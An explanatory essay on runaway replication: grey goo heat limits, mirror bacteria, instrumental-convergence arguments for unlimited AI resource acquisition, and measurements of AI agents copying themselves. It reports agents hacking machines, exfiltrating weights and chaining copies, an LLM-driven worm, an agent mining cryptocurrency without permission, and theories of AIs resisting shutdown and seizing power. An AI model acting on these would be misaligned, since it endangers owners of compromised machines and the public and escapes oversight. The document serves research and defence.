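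**Scarce elements.** Existing designs for nanomachines also use elements that are rare in living things. Sulphur makes up 4 to 8 percent of their mass, but only 0.2 percent of the human body. A machine that had to wait for enough sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or about five days instead of three hours. This limit is weak, though, because a designer could choose a different composition.

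**Waste heat.** Freitas considered heat the most restrictive physical limit. Building machines gives off heat, and he assumed 100 megajoules for every kilogram built. This was Drexler's estimate for chemical processes that nobody had designed to save energy. The Earth can lose the extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets hotter. Any ceiling on temperature is therefore also a ceiling on how fast the machines can build. The shortest time in which they can release an amount of heat E without exceeding the ceiling is

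t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here T is the temperature ceiling in kelvins, ε measures how well the Earth's surface radiates (Freitas used 0.97, where 1 is perfect), σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, and P is the 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight the Earth receives. The first term in the denominator is the heat the Earth radiates at temperature T. Subtracting P leaves the share available to the machines.

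Without machines, the Earth in this simple model settles at 281 K (8°C). If the temperature limit is 300 K (27°C), the machines can release at most 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 30 percent of what the Sun supplies. A population that doubles every 100 seconds reaches that output when its mass is 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001 percent of all living matter. This happens less than three hours after release, unless distance has already slowed the population's growth.

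From then on, the machines can add only a fixed mass each second, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculated that the remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. He calculated 20 months for goo that raised global temperatures by only about 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists.

Freitas calculated his two figures differently. Converting all living matter at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release 5 × 10²³ joules. At the lower temperature, the Earth could shed that much heat in about 19 months, close to Freitas's 20. At 300 K, it would take less than four months. Freitas arrived at seven because he assigned the heat of the entire conversion to the final doubling alone, then doubled the resulting time to allow for the earlier doublings. The table applies his formula once to the whole conversion,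 for three levels of energy use.

| Temperature ceiling | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 16 weeks | 11 days | 3 hours |
| 320 K (47°C) | 7 weeks | 5 days | 70 minutes |
| 373 K (100°C) | 16 days | 38 hours | 23 minutes |

These times could all be about three quarters shorter if only 23 percent of living matter ended up as machines, as Freitas assumed in his two-hour calculation, because there would be less to build. The shortest times in the last column don't matter in practice, because unchecked doubling would itself take three hours.

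The oceans could absorb the heat from burning all living matter and warm by only about a hundredth of a degree, if the heat spread through them evenly. This doesn't remove the limit, because the machines would be sitting on leaves and wood, surrounded by still air, which conducts heat badly. If the heat stayed in the machines and the matter they were consuming, it would raise their temperature by about 5,000 degrees.

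The bottom row of the table is close to the highest temperature the goo could tolerate. Above 100°C water boils, so the machines would lose the liquid they might need for their chemistry, and at about 230°C wood and paper begin to catch fire. Because of this heat limit, machines as wasteful as Freitas assumed would need at least a couple of weeks to consume the biosphere. His longer times apply only if the machines limit their heat output to keep the Earth cooler, and the only reason he gave for doing so was to avoid detection.

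### How much the warning would be worth

Freitas concluded that, in every scenario he examined, vigilant monitoring would detect the goo early enough for an effective defence. Fast goo would give off detectable heat, so he recommended that satellites watch the Earth's whole surface in infrared. Slow goo might escape the satellites, but it would need many years to do its damage and would have to outpace regrowth, which he put at 0.4 to 10 percent of all living matter a year. People could still find it by taking samples.

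The programmer Hal Finney read the paper that May and praised its numbers but not its conclusion. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list message, Finney (2000) called the 20-month scenario absurd because it requires that nobody notice anything except the temperature, when people would notice the loss of New York first. Since the goo could not stay hidden to the end, its designer would have no reason to make it so slow.

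Finney's second objection was to Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Plants use about 38, and Drexler thought 0.1 possible in theory. At 10 megajoules, Freitas's seven months shrink to about three weeks. Freitas had defended his figure by arguing that early designs would be wasteful, and that a machine able to digest every kind of organism would need especially complicated chemistry. That is a reasonable guess about the first such machines, but it gives no lasting protection, because any reduction in the energy used per kilogram shortens the warning time by the same factor.

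He also objected that defenders might detect goo and still fail to stop it. Freitas believed defenders would have the advantage because they could prepare in advance, would not have to replicate while fighting, and would find it easier to disable a machine than to build one. But his proposed patrol for the living world consists of 10²¹ microscopic robots that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney pointed out that this patrol would be among the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable, while the goo it was meant to fight would be less efficient than a green plant. He argued that goo could have destroyed the world "ten times over" before anyone finished building the patrol. Freitas and Merkle quote Joy calling such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

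One of Freitas's own scenarios supports Finney. "Gray dust" would float in the air, powered by sunlight, and build copies of itself from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. After 1.85 days, it would reach 1 percent of the amount needed to cover the sky, enough for instruments that measure sunlight to detect it. The other 99 percent would take only another three and a half hours.

Freitas proposed clearing the replicating dust from the air with 88,000 tonnes of robots that do not replicate, launched from a million sites and towing a fine net around the planet. One sweep would take about a day. The robots would have to be in place before the outbreak, unless much better dust monitors gave an earlier warning. They could still catch up after the sky went dark, because the dust would have no additional sunlight to capture and would no longer grow exponentially. The dust would need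 another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

Freitas's heat limit constrains wasteful machines and rules out the two-hour catastrophe. But his confidence that a warning would be enough depends on defences that nobody had built, and on the goo needing to convert most of the living world to do its damage. He also described a malicious version that would multiply quietly, stop copying itself and then attack. This version would need much less material, so it would give off much less heat while it grew.

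### Whether anyone could build it

All these calculations assume that such machines are possible. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought they were not. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that they would "never" arrive.

He had two main objections. A robot arm that assembles things atom by atom would need many fingers to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and stay attached.

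Two years later the two men debated this in four letters, published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right positions, where they would bond through ordinary chemistry. He pointed to enzymes and ribosomes as molecular machines that work without fingers.

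Smalley turned this comparison into a dilemma. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water. If Drexler's machines used something similar, they would be limited to what such chemistry can produce, which excludes steel and silicon, and they would share the weaknesses of living things. If they worked without water, they would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler chose to do without water and described a factory in which computer-directed conveyors and positioning devices would replace solvents and random motion. He argued that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that if a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could choose a different reaction. Smalley answered that probably very few reactions would work this way. Pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, he said, but rarely the desired one, and controlling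 the outcome would take something very much like an enzyme.

Drexler argued from calculations and Smalley from his experience as a chemist, and neither had an experiment that could settle the matter. Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler since. Drexler had already moved away from free-living replicators by the time of their debate, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need them.

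The dispute also concerned public opinion. Baum reports that Smalley feared talk of dangers would reduce public support for nanotechnology, and names Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* as notable examples. Drexler accused Smalley of trying to calm people with false claims of impossibility.

Smalley's argument counts against dry machines made of diamond, but he accepted that replicators could work in water, as bacteria do. His argument therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous replicator that is a new kind of living thing.

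### Mirror bacteria

The closest present-day concern to grey goo is a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things generally use only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its molecules would fit together as well as those of an ordinary bacterium, but they would not fit the molecules of other organisms.

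This mismatch could protect a mirror bacterium from the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria. Viruses that kill bacteria have to recognise their host and use its machinery to reproduce, and a mirror cell's machinery would be the wrong way round for them. Microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting it. Immune systems might miss it, because they recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. Ordinary bacteria can double in 20 minutes but have not overrun the planet, partly because so many things eat or kill them. A mirror bacterium might grow more slowly and still spread, because fewer things would eat or kill it.

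*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors, 2024), published in *Science*, warned of the dangers of mirror organisms. In a later article for Think Global Health, two of the 38 wrote that such organisms could be possible within 10 to 30 years and might resist many of the human body's immune defences. Some of the 38 had spent years working towards the technology they warned against.

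A mirror bacterium would not be grey goo in Drexler's sense, because it could not be omnivorous. Most of the food in living matter would have the wrong handedness for it. It would have to live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, or on sunlight if its builders copied a photosynthetic species. The danger is that it would infect people, animals and plants and persist in soil and water. Freitas's infrared satellites would be of little use against it, because an infection can kill its host without giving off much heat.

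The scientists planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to examine the risks. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that by June 2026 some researchers were pushing for a ban or at least tight restrictions. That November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still described mirror life as nonexistent but possibly achievable in 10 to 30 years.

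There is wide agreement that nobody should build a mirror cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that "pretty much everyone" agreed. Preventing it is harder, because researchers have good reasons to make mirror molecules. The body's enzymes break these molecules down slowly, so they could be used in longer-lasting medicines. But better methods of producing them would also bring a mirror cell closer.

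## Why might an AI acquire resources without limit?

Unlike grey goo or mirror bacteria, an AI with a goal would take resources only if that served the goal. The argument that almost any goal would lead it to take more and more resources comes mainly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Later writers have tried to prove parts of the argument, and others have argued that it proves much less than it seems to.

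### The argument in steps

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, behave rationally, keep their goals from changing, protect themselves, and acquire resources.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. Omohundro said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't play chess while switched off. It would break into other computers and copy itself, an ability that researchers have since begun to measure in real systems. It would also steal resources, because space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal.

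Omohundro based his expectation of such single-mindedness on economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. He argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and end up acting as if it gave every outcome a score, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected score. Bostrom was less sure about this step, since an agent that never meets anyone who exploits its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. He also found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

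Bostrom combined the idea with what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Put together, the argument runs:

1. A sufficiently capable AI chooses the actions that best serve its final goal.
2. Its intelligence does not determine that goal, which may include no concern for people.
3. For almost any final goal, more resources make success likelier or more complete.
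4. The AI therefore has a reason to acquire resources.
5. With advanced technology, another unit of resources is always worth more to the AI than it costs, however much the AI already has.
6. Nothing else the AI cares about, and no rival, outweighs this reason.
7. The AI therefore keeps acquiring resources until physics stops it.

The first four steps describe an AI that wants some resources, as any household does. The claim that another unit is always worth the effort of acquiring it removes the limit, and the claim that nothing outweighs acquiring that unit makes the AI dangerous to people.

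The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People and everything they depend on are made of matter that it could turn into paperclips. According to the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence*, Bostrom does not believe this will happen. He chose a trivial goal to show that an AI could be dangerous without malice.

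In his 2012 paper, Bostrom expected a resource-seeking AI to send von Neumann probes in all directions, creating a growing sphere of infrastructure around its home planet. He also thought molecular nanotechnology would be useful for an extremely wide range of goals. In his account, the AI would therefore build self-replicating machines as tools.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* connected these ideas to existential catastrophe, which it presented as the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged this claim, writing only that one could begin to see "the outlines of an argument" for fearing this outcome.

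### When "useful" becomes "unlimited"

Let R be the amount of resources an AI has acquired, and let c be the progress toward its goal that it gives up to acquire each unit. For a paperclip maximiser acquiring steel by the tonne, c is the number of paperclips it could have made with the effort it spent getting one tonne.

If every unit adds the same value v, the AI's net gain is

(v − c) × R

As long as each extra unit of resources adds more to an AI's goal than acquiring it takes away, the AI's net gain keeps growing and it never has a reason to stop. The paperclip maximiser is in this position because its billionth tonne of steel makes as many paperclips as its first.

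For most goals, each extra unit probably helps less than the one before. Suppose that complete success is worth 1 and that the value of R units is

V(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k)

where a larger k means that the AI needs more resources to get close to complete success. The next unit then adds about (1/k) × e^(−R/k), and the AI stops when this falls to c, which happens at

R = k × ln(1/(kc))

With k = 100 and c = 0.0001, it stops at about 460 units, having achieved 99 percent of what it could. If c, the cost per unit, were 0.01 or more, it would not acquire any.

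When resources are easier to acquire, the AI acquires more before stopping, but how much more depends on the shape of the curve. The table compares this goal with one whose value is R/(R + k), which also has a ceiling of 1 but approaches it more slowly. For both goals, k is 100.

| Cost per unit | Stopping point if value is 1 − e^(−R/k) | Stopping point if value is R/(R + k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 460 units | 900 units |
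| 0.0000001 | 1,151 units | about 31,500 units |
| 0.0000000001 | 1,842 units | about 1 million units |
| 0 | never stops | never stops |

When resources become a million times easier to obtain, the first AI takes four times as much and the second over a thousand times as much. We therefore cannot tell how much an AI will take to reach a goal from the goal's maximum value alone.

Bostrom thought the resources an AI must use to acquire more would fall to almost nothing because, as Tipler had argued, whoever sends self-replicating probes has to build only the first one that works. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, or computers to work out better uses for the planet. An AI that gives little weight to the distant future might still keep acquiring resources, because it would care as little about the resources needed for a probe launched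 in 100 million years as about those the probe would bring in.

He also listed exceptions. An AI without the technology to expand efficiently might gain too little from expansion to justify the resources it used. If an AI had powerful rivals, they might already have taken everything within its reach. An AI that doubted its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. Self-replicating probes seem to be one such technology, given Sagan and Newman's worry about faulty copies.

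An AI may not stop even if its goal has a definite end. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it checks. Suppose it begins with a 1 percent chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to its chance of success, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If the AI treats the effort of a check as equal to losing 0.0001 of that chance, it stops after two checks. If it gives the effort a millionth of that weight, it stops after eight, and if it gives the effort no weight, it never stops. Each check might need more instruments and computers than the last.

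The example depends on an AI that pursues even the tiniest improvement. Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could instead "satisfice", meaning that it accepts any plan that is good enough. Such an AI could make its 32 paperclips, count them once and stop. But it wouldn't have to stop, because, as *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) points out, building a second, powerful AI to pursue the goal would also be good enough.

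Acquiring resources also takes time, which can conflict with an AI's goal. Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk, so the AI would go straight to the shop.

### What the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether an AI would leave alone a part of the universe that it did not care about. Their model divides the universe into separate regions, and the agent acts in all of them. The resources it holds determine which actions it can take. It assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses a strategy that maximizes the sum of those values.

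"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" defines a "cheap lunch" as a plan that brings in resources and eventually replaces any it uses, such as building solar panels that recover the energy used to make them. The paper proves that every optimal strategy takes resources from a region the agent is indifferent to if the region offers a cheap lunch and the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

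The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes some resources. To show it taking nearly all of them, they use a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into a useless X and yields one unit of energy, or it can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

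Suppose an agent scores one point for each 1 in a region that starts as 0000, but doesn't care about a neighbouring region, where people live, that starts as 1010. Using only its own region, it can burn two bits for the energy to flip the other two, ending with XX11 (X marks a burned bit) and a score of 2. If it burns the neighbouring region instead, it can flip all four of its own bits and score 4, leaving the people's region as XXXX. If the agent did care about the people's region, it would still fill it with 1s or burn it for energy, leaving at most one 0, whatever pattern the people preferred.

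Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer Tipler, who claimed in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. They reply that an AI could take the Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, and would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, and cite Freitas's estimate of the energy stored in living matter, which grey goo would also use as fuel. They also expect an AI to trade with people only as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force.

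The model assumes that the agent can always find the best strategy, which in practice would take something close to omniscience, and that it stands outside the world it acts on. The conclusion also depends heavily on the agent's indifference. If the agent values people's welfare more than what it could gain from their resources, the theorem doesn't establish whether it would take them.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to establish a single result that covers most goals. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. In their main example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to permanent shutdown, another to a room with one place where the agent can stay for good, and the third to a room with two such places.

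They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward from the best possible policy starting in state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't change. E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Each of the two places where the agent can stay in the larger room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

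To avoid assuming which goals are likely, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. They prove that, for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is best in at least half of these shufflings. Such an agent ends up in the highest-reward state where it can stay, and shutdown is only one of four such states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raised the figure for this example to three quarters. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

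These results are about keeping options open and do not address whether an agent would ever have enough resources. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Their theorems also apply only to agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments.

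### Why useful things may go unpursued

A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about robbing a bank. He would not do it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that writers on AI often run together:

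- Power and resources would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue them.
- Those agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim is strong enough to support a prediction of catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorems establish it.

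He challenges the theorems by replacing shutdown in their example with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it has more places to stay than either room, so by the same mathematics most reward functions favour going there. If that result really predicts behaviour, people can easily remove the danger by offering AIs a Dreamland. If it does not, because any sensible agent would regard all ways of counting sheep as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to behaviour all along.

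This objection is serious because it shows that the answer can depend on how the modeler divides the world into states. A defender of the theorems could reply that extra resources make genuinely different outcomes possible, such as a cured disease or a finished proof, while one sheep is much like another. That seems right, but it is a claim about what AIs will value, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such claim.

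Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about a real agent. Someone who helps an old woman across the road would become a robber if the values they give to helping her and robbing her were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shufflings that favour crime, but it does not make the helper any more likely to commit a crime. People's values have causes, and so do an AI's. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards, but warned that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

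Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we know nothing about what an AI wants. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random value, independent of all the others, to each complete way the world could turn out. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if one brings in far more resources.

He does find three biases when Sia has more options or makes a series of choices. She leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires in many cases, and towards actions that lead to more choices later. If someone offers her a different prize each day for ten days and she can take only one, the first day's prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the idea that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

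None of these biases amounts to a general preference for resources, or even for survival. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one in six chance of killing her and otherwise gives her the same choice again. Pulling the trigger can lead to more choices, so the bias towards having choices favours it.

Gallow's result undermines the argument from pure ignorance about an AI's desires, but nobody would build an AI with Sia's desires. She might prefer a world with slightly fewer resources for no reason connected to anything else in it. Companies train AI systems to write software, make money and answer scientific questions, and computing power and cash help with all of these. His criticism does not defeat an argument for resource-seeking that starts from such goals, but that argument depends on evidence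 about what AIs actually want, and Gallow calls for more of it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that agents converge on seeking power, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This fits the calculation above. A weak AI that seizes a data centre will probably lose it, along with its freedom to act, while an AI that nobody can resist risks almost nothing by taking more.

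Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also suggest that an AI might want power only moderately. They compare it to a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy every competitor, perhaps because it places some modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. But the state's restraint then comes from valuing those people. A moderate desire for resources gives little protection if the AI loses nothing by taking them and places no value on the people it takes them from.

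Much therefore depends on how badly an AI's goals could go wrong. Thorstad notes that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would have the wrong goals but would hardly disempower humanity as a result. He also discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to make such a mistake. The answer shows that the model knew what people would object to, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave after training that rewards it for finishing tasks.

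### What AI agents have taken so far

In a case that became public in early 2026, an experimental agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing power into money, which is useful for almost any goal, so this looks like a small instance of what Omohundro predicted.

The agent could have started mining for several reasons, however. An agent tries many actions in training, and mining may have been just one of them. It may have been mining to get money for some purpose. Or its training may have made it inclined to gather resources whatever its task. The mining alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. There would be better evidence of a general inclination to gather resources if an agent kept mining after finishing its task, did so across unrelated tasks, or accepted a worse result on its task in return for more money.

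The difference matters for predicting when an agent will stop acquiring resources. An agent that takes extra processors to meet a deadline has no further use for them once the job is done. One with a standing drive to accumulate would seek processors whether or not it had a job to do. The first agent can still do serious harm, but how much it acquires depends on its task.

Simple game-playing systems have come closer to a standing drive to acquire resources. Thorstad describes one that Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Shah and colleagues reported a similar failure that year in an agent that had learned to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. In new surroundings, it kept cutting as fast as it could until it had destroyed the forest.

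Training led these systems to pursue keys or timber as ends in themselves. Omohundro and Bostrom described a different route to hoarding, in which an AI reasons that resources will help it achieve its other goals. Selection could be a third route, if AIs copied themselves and the copies that acquired the most came to outnumber the rest. Thorstad replies that the two trained systems were very simple, and that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and leave the chests shut. But an AI could explain the mistake and still make it, as people often do with their own bad habits.

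An agent without any such habit could still accumulate resources indefinitely if its task had no end. The task of booking a flight ends when the airline confirms the seat. But an agent told to make a company as much money as possible is in the same position as the paperclip maximiser, because no amount of money would complete the task.

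## Can AI systems copy themselves today?

An AI with an open-ended task could benefit from copying itself, because the copies could all work at once, and those on other machines would survive if somebody switched off the original. AI companies and international statements have listed self-replication among the danger signs for years, and researchers have now measured how well AI systems can do it. In the most advanced tests so far, AI agents broke into computers, installed working models there, and set the new copies to attack more computers. But the researchers had told the agents to do this, and the computers had weak defences or none.

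### What an AI has to copy

The core of a language model is its weights, a file of numbers set by training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen series.

Besides the model's weights, a working agent needs a program that runs them, a second program (the "harness") that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, and a prompt that gives it a task. All of this needs a machine with enough memory, usually one with a powerful graphics chip, or GPU.

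Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model can't normally read its own weights. But an agent with access to the weights file can make an exact copy of it without interpreting its contents, as von Neumann's copier does with its tape.

The agent can copy itself only onto computers that already exist, and Hintze compares this dependence to that of viruses on their hosts. Each copy takes over or rents a computer, so the number of copies can't exceed what existing computers can run unless somebody builds more.

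### When copies multiply

Owners clean infected machines, so an AI that can copy itself will not necessarily multiply. Suppose that each copy gains b new machines a day and lasts L days on average before somebody removes it. The average number of new copies that each copy makes in that time is its reproduction number:

R = b × L

The population grows only if R is above one. While suitable machines are plentiful, its doubling time in days is

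T = ln 2 / (b − 1/L)

If each copy spreads to a new machine every five days and lasts ten days, the reproduction number (R) is 2 and the population doubles about once a week. If defenders remove copies after four days instead of ten, R drops to 0.8 and the population dies out, even though each copy spreads as fast as before. Defenders can therefore stop the growth without preventing every infection, as long as they remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves.

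Growth also slows as the copies use up their feedstock of suitable machines. If R is 2 at the start, it falls to 1 once half of those machines are infected or repaired, because each attempt is then half as likely to find an open one. The tests so far give some idea of b under favourable conditions but almost no idea of L, because they measured spread, not defence.

### From separate skills to complete copies

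In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, which separately tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of their owner's storage, installing a model on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models could do many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

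*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 task families. That score counts a task as solved if any one of ten tries works, so a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of its tries can score above 50 percent. Making a complete copy is harder, because the steps have to succeed one after another. An agent that completes each of four steps half the time completes all four about 6 percent of the time.

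In the same year, Pan and colleagues tested self-copying as a single task. According to Air and colleagues' description of the test, an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B made a working copy of itself in 70 percent of trials. The agent already had access to the destination machine, so it did not have to break in.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research added the step of breaking into another machine. In their main test, a server ran two simulated machines. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application with one deliberate weakness. The researchers prompted the agent to take control of the second machine and set up a working model there, and no human helped after that. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

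| Model | Total runs | Refused | Took control of the target | Transferred the weights | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

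Excluding refusals, the success rate rose from 6 percent for Opus 4 to 81 percent for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made no working copies in 132 runs, while GPT-5.4 made 12 in 36. Opus 4 could already break in every time, and nearly all of the improvement came in the later steps of moving a very large file and getting the model to run on an unfamiliar machine.

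However, the researchers gave the Claude and GPT models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install, because those models' own weights were on their makers' servers, out of the agents' reach. The 81 percent figure therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another model on a machine it has broken into. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in a third of the runs it did not refuse.

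If each copy had only one attempt, none of these rates would produce growth, because R would equal the success rate, which is always below one. At a success rate of 33 percent, each copy needs at least four attempts before its removal for R to exceed one. At Qwen3.5-122B's rate of 19 percent, it needs at least six.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make copies. They saved a machine that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over and used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target. The success rate was 9 percent at this second step and 6 percent at a third. A chain with one try at each step would complete all three about once in a thousand times.

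The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain on real rented machines. It started in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, with a different weakness to find at each stop. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, after which the researchers ended the experiment. This single chain shows that such copying is possible, but not how often it would work. Each copy attacked just one further machine, so there were four agents at the end, whereas unchecked doubling would have produced eight.

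The targets were easy because they had no web application firewalls or intrusion detection software, and the agent had the address of its target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that an agent can both break into and run on. On the other hand, they did not train any model for the task, and newer models have since come out.

### A worm on a vulnerable network

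A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the flaws it exploits. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets. The model is open-weight and fits on a single GPU, so no company can cut off the worm's access to it by closing an account.

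The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They had given every machine a common real-world weakness. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. In at least one run it reached a seventh generation, meaning a copy seven steps from the original. The average was about five generations.

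Counting the machine where it began, the worm grew from one machine to 21.4 in 168 hours. Its average doubling time was therefore

T = 168 / log₂(21.4) ≈ 38 hours

There is no good reason to expect it to keep up this pace, which would bring it to a million machines in about a month.

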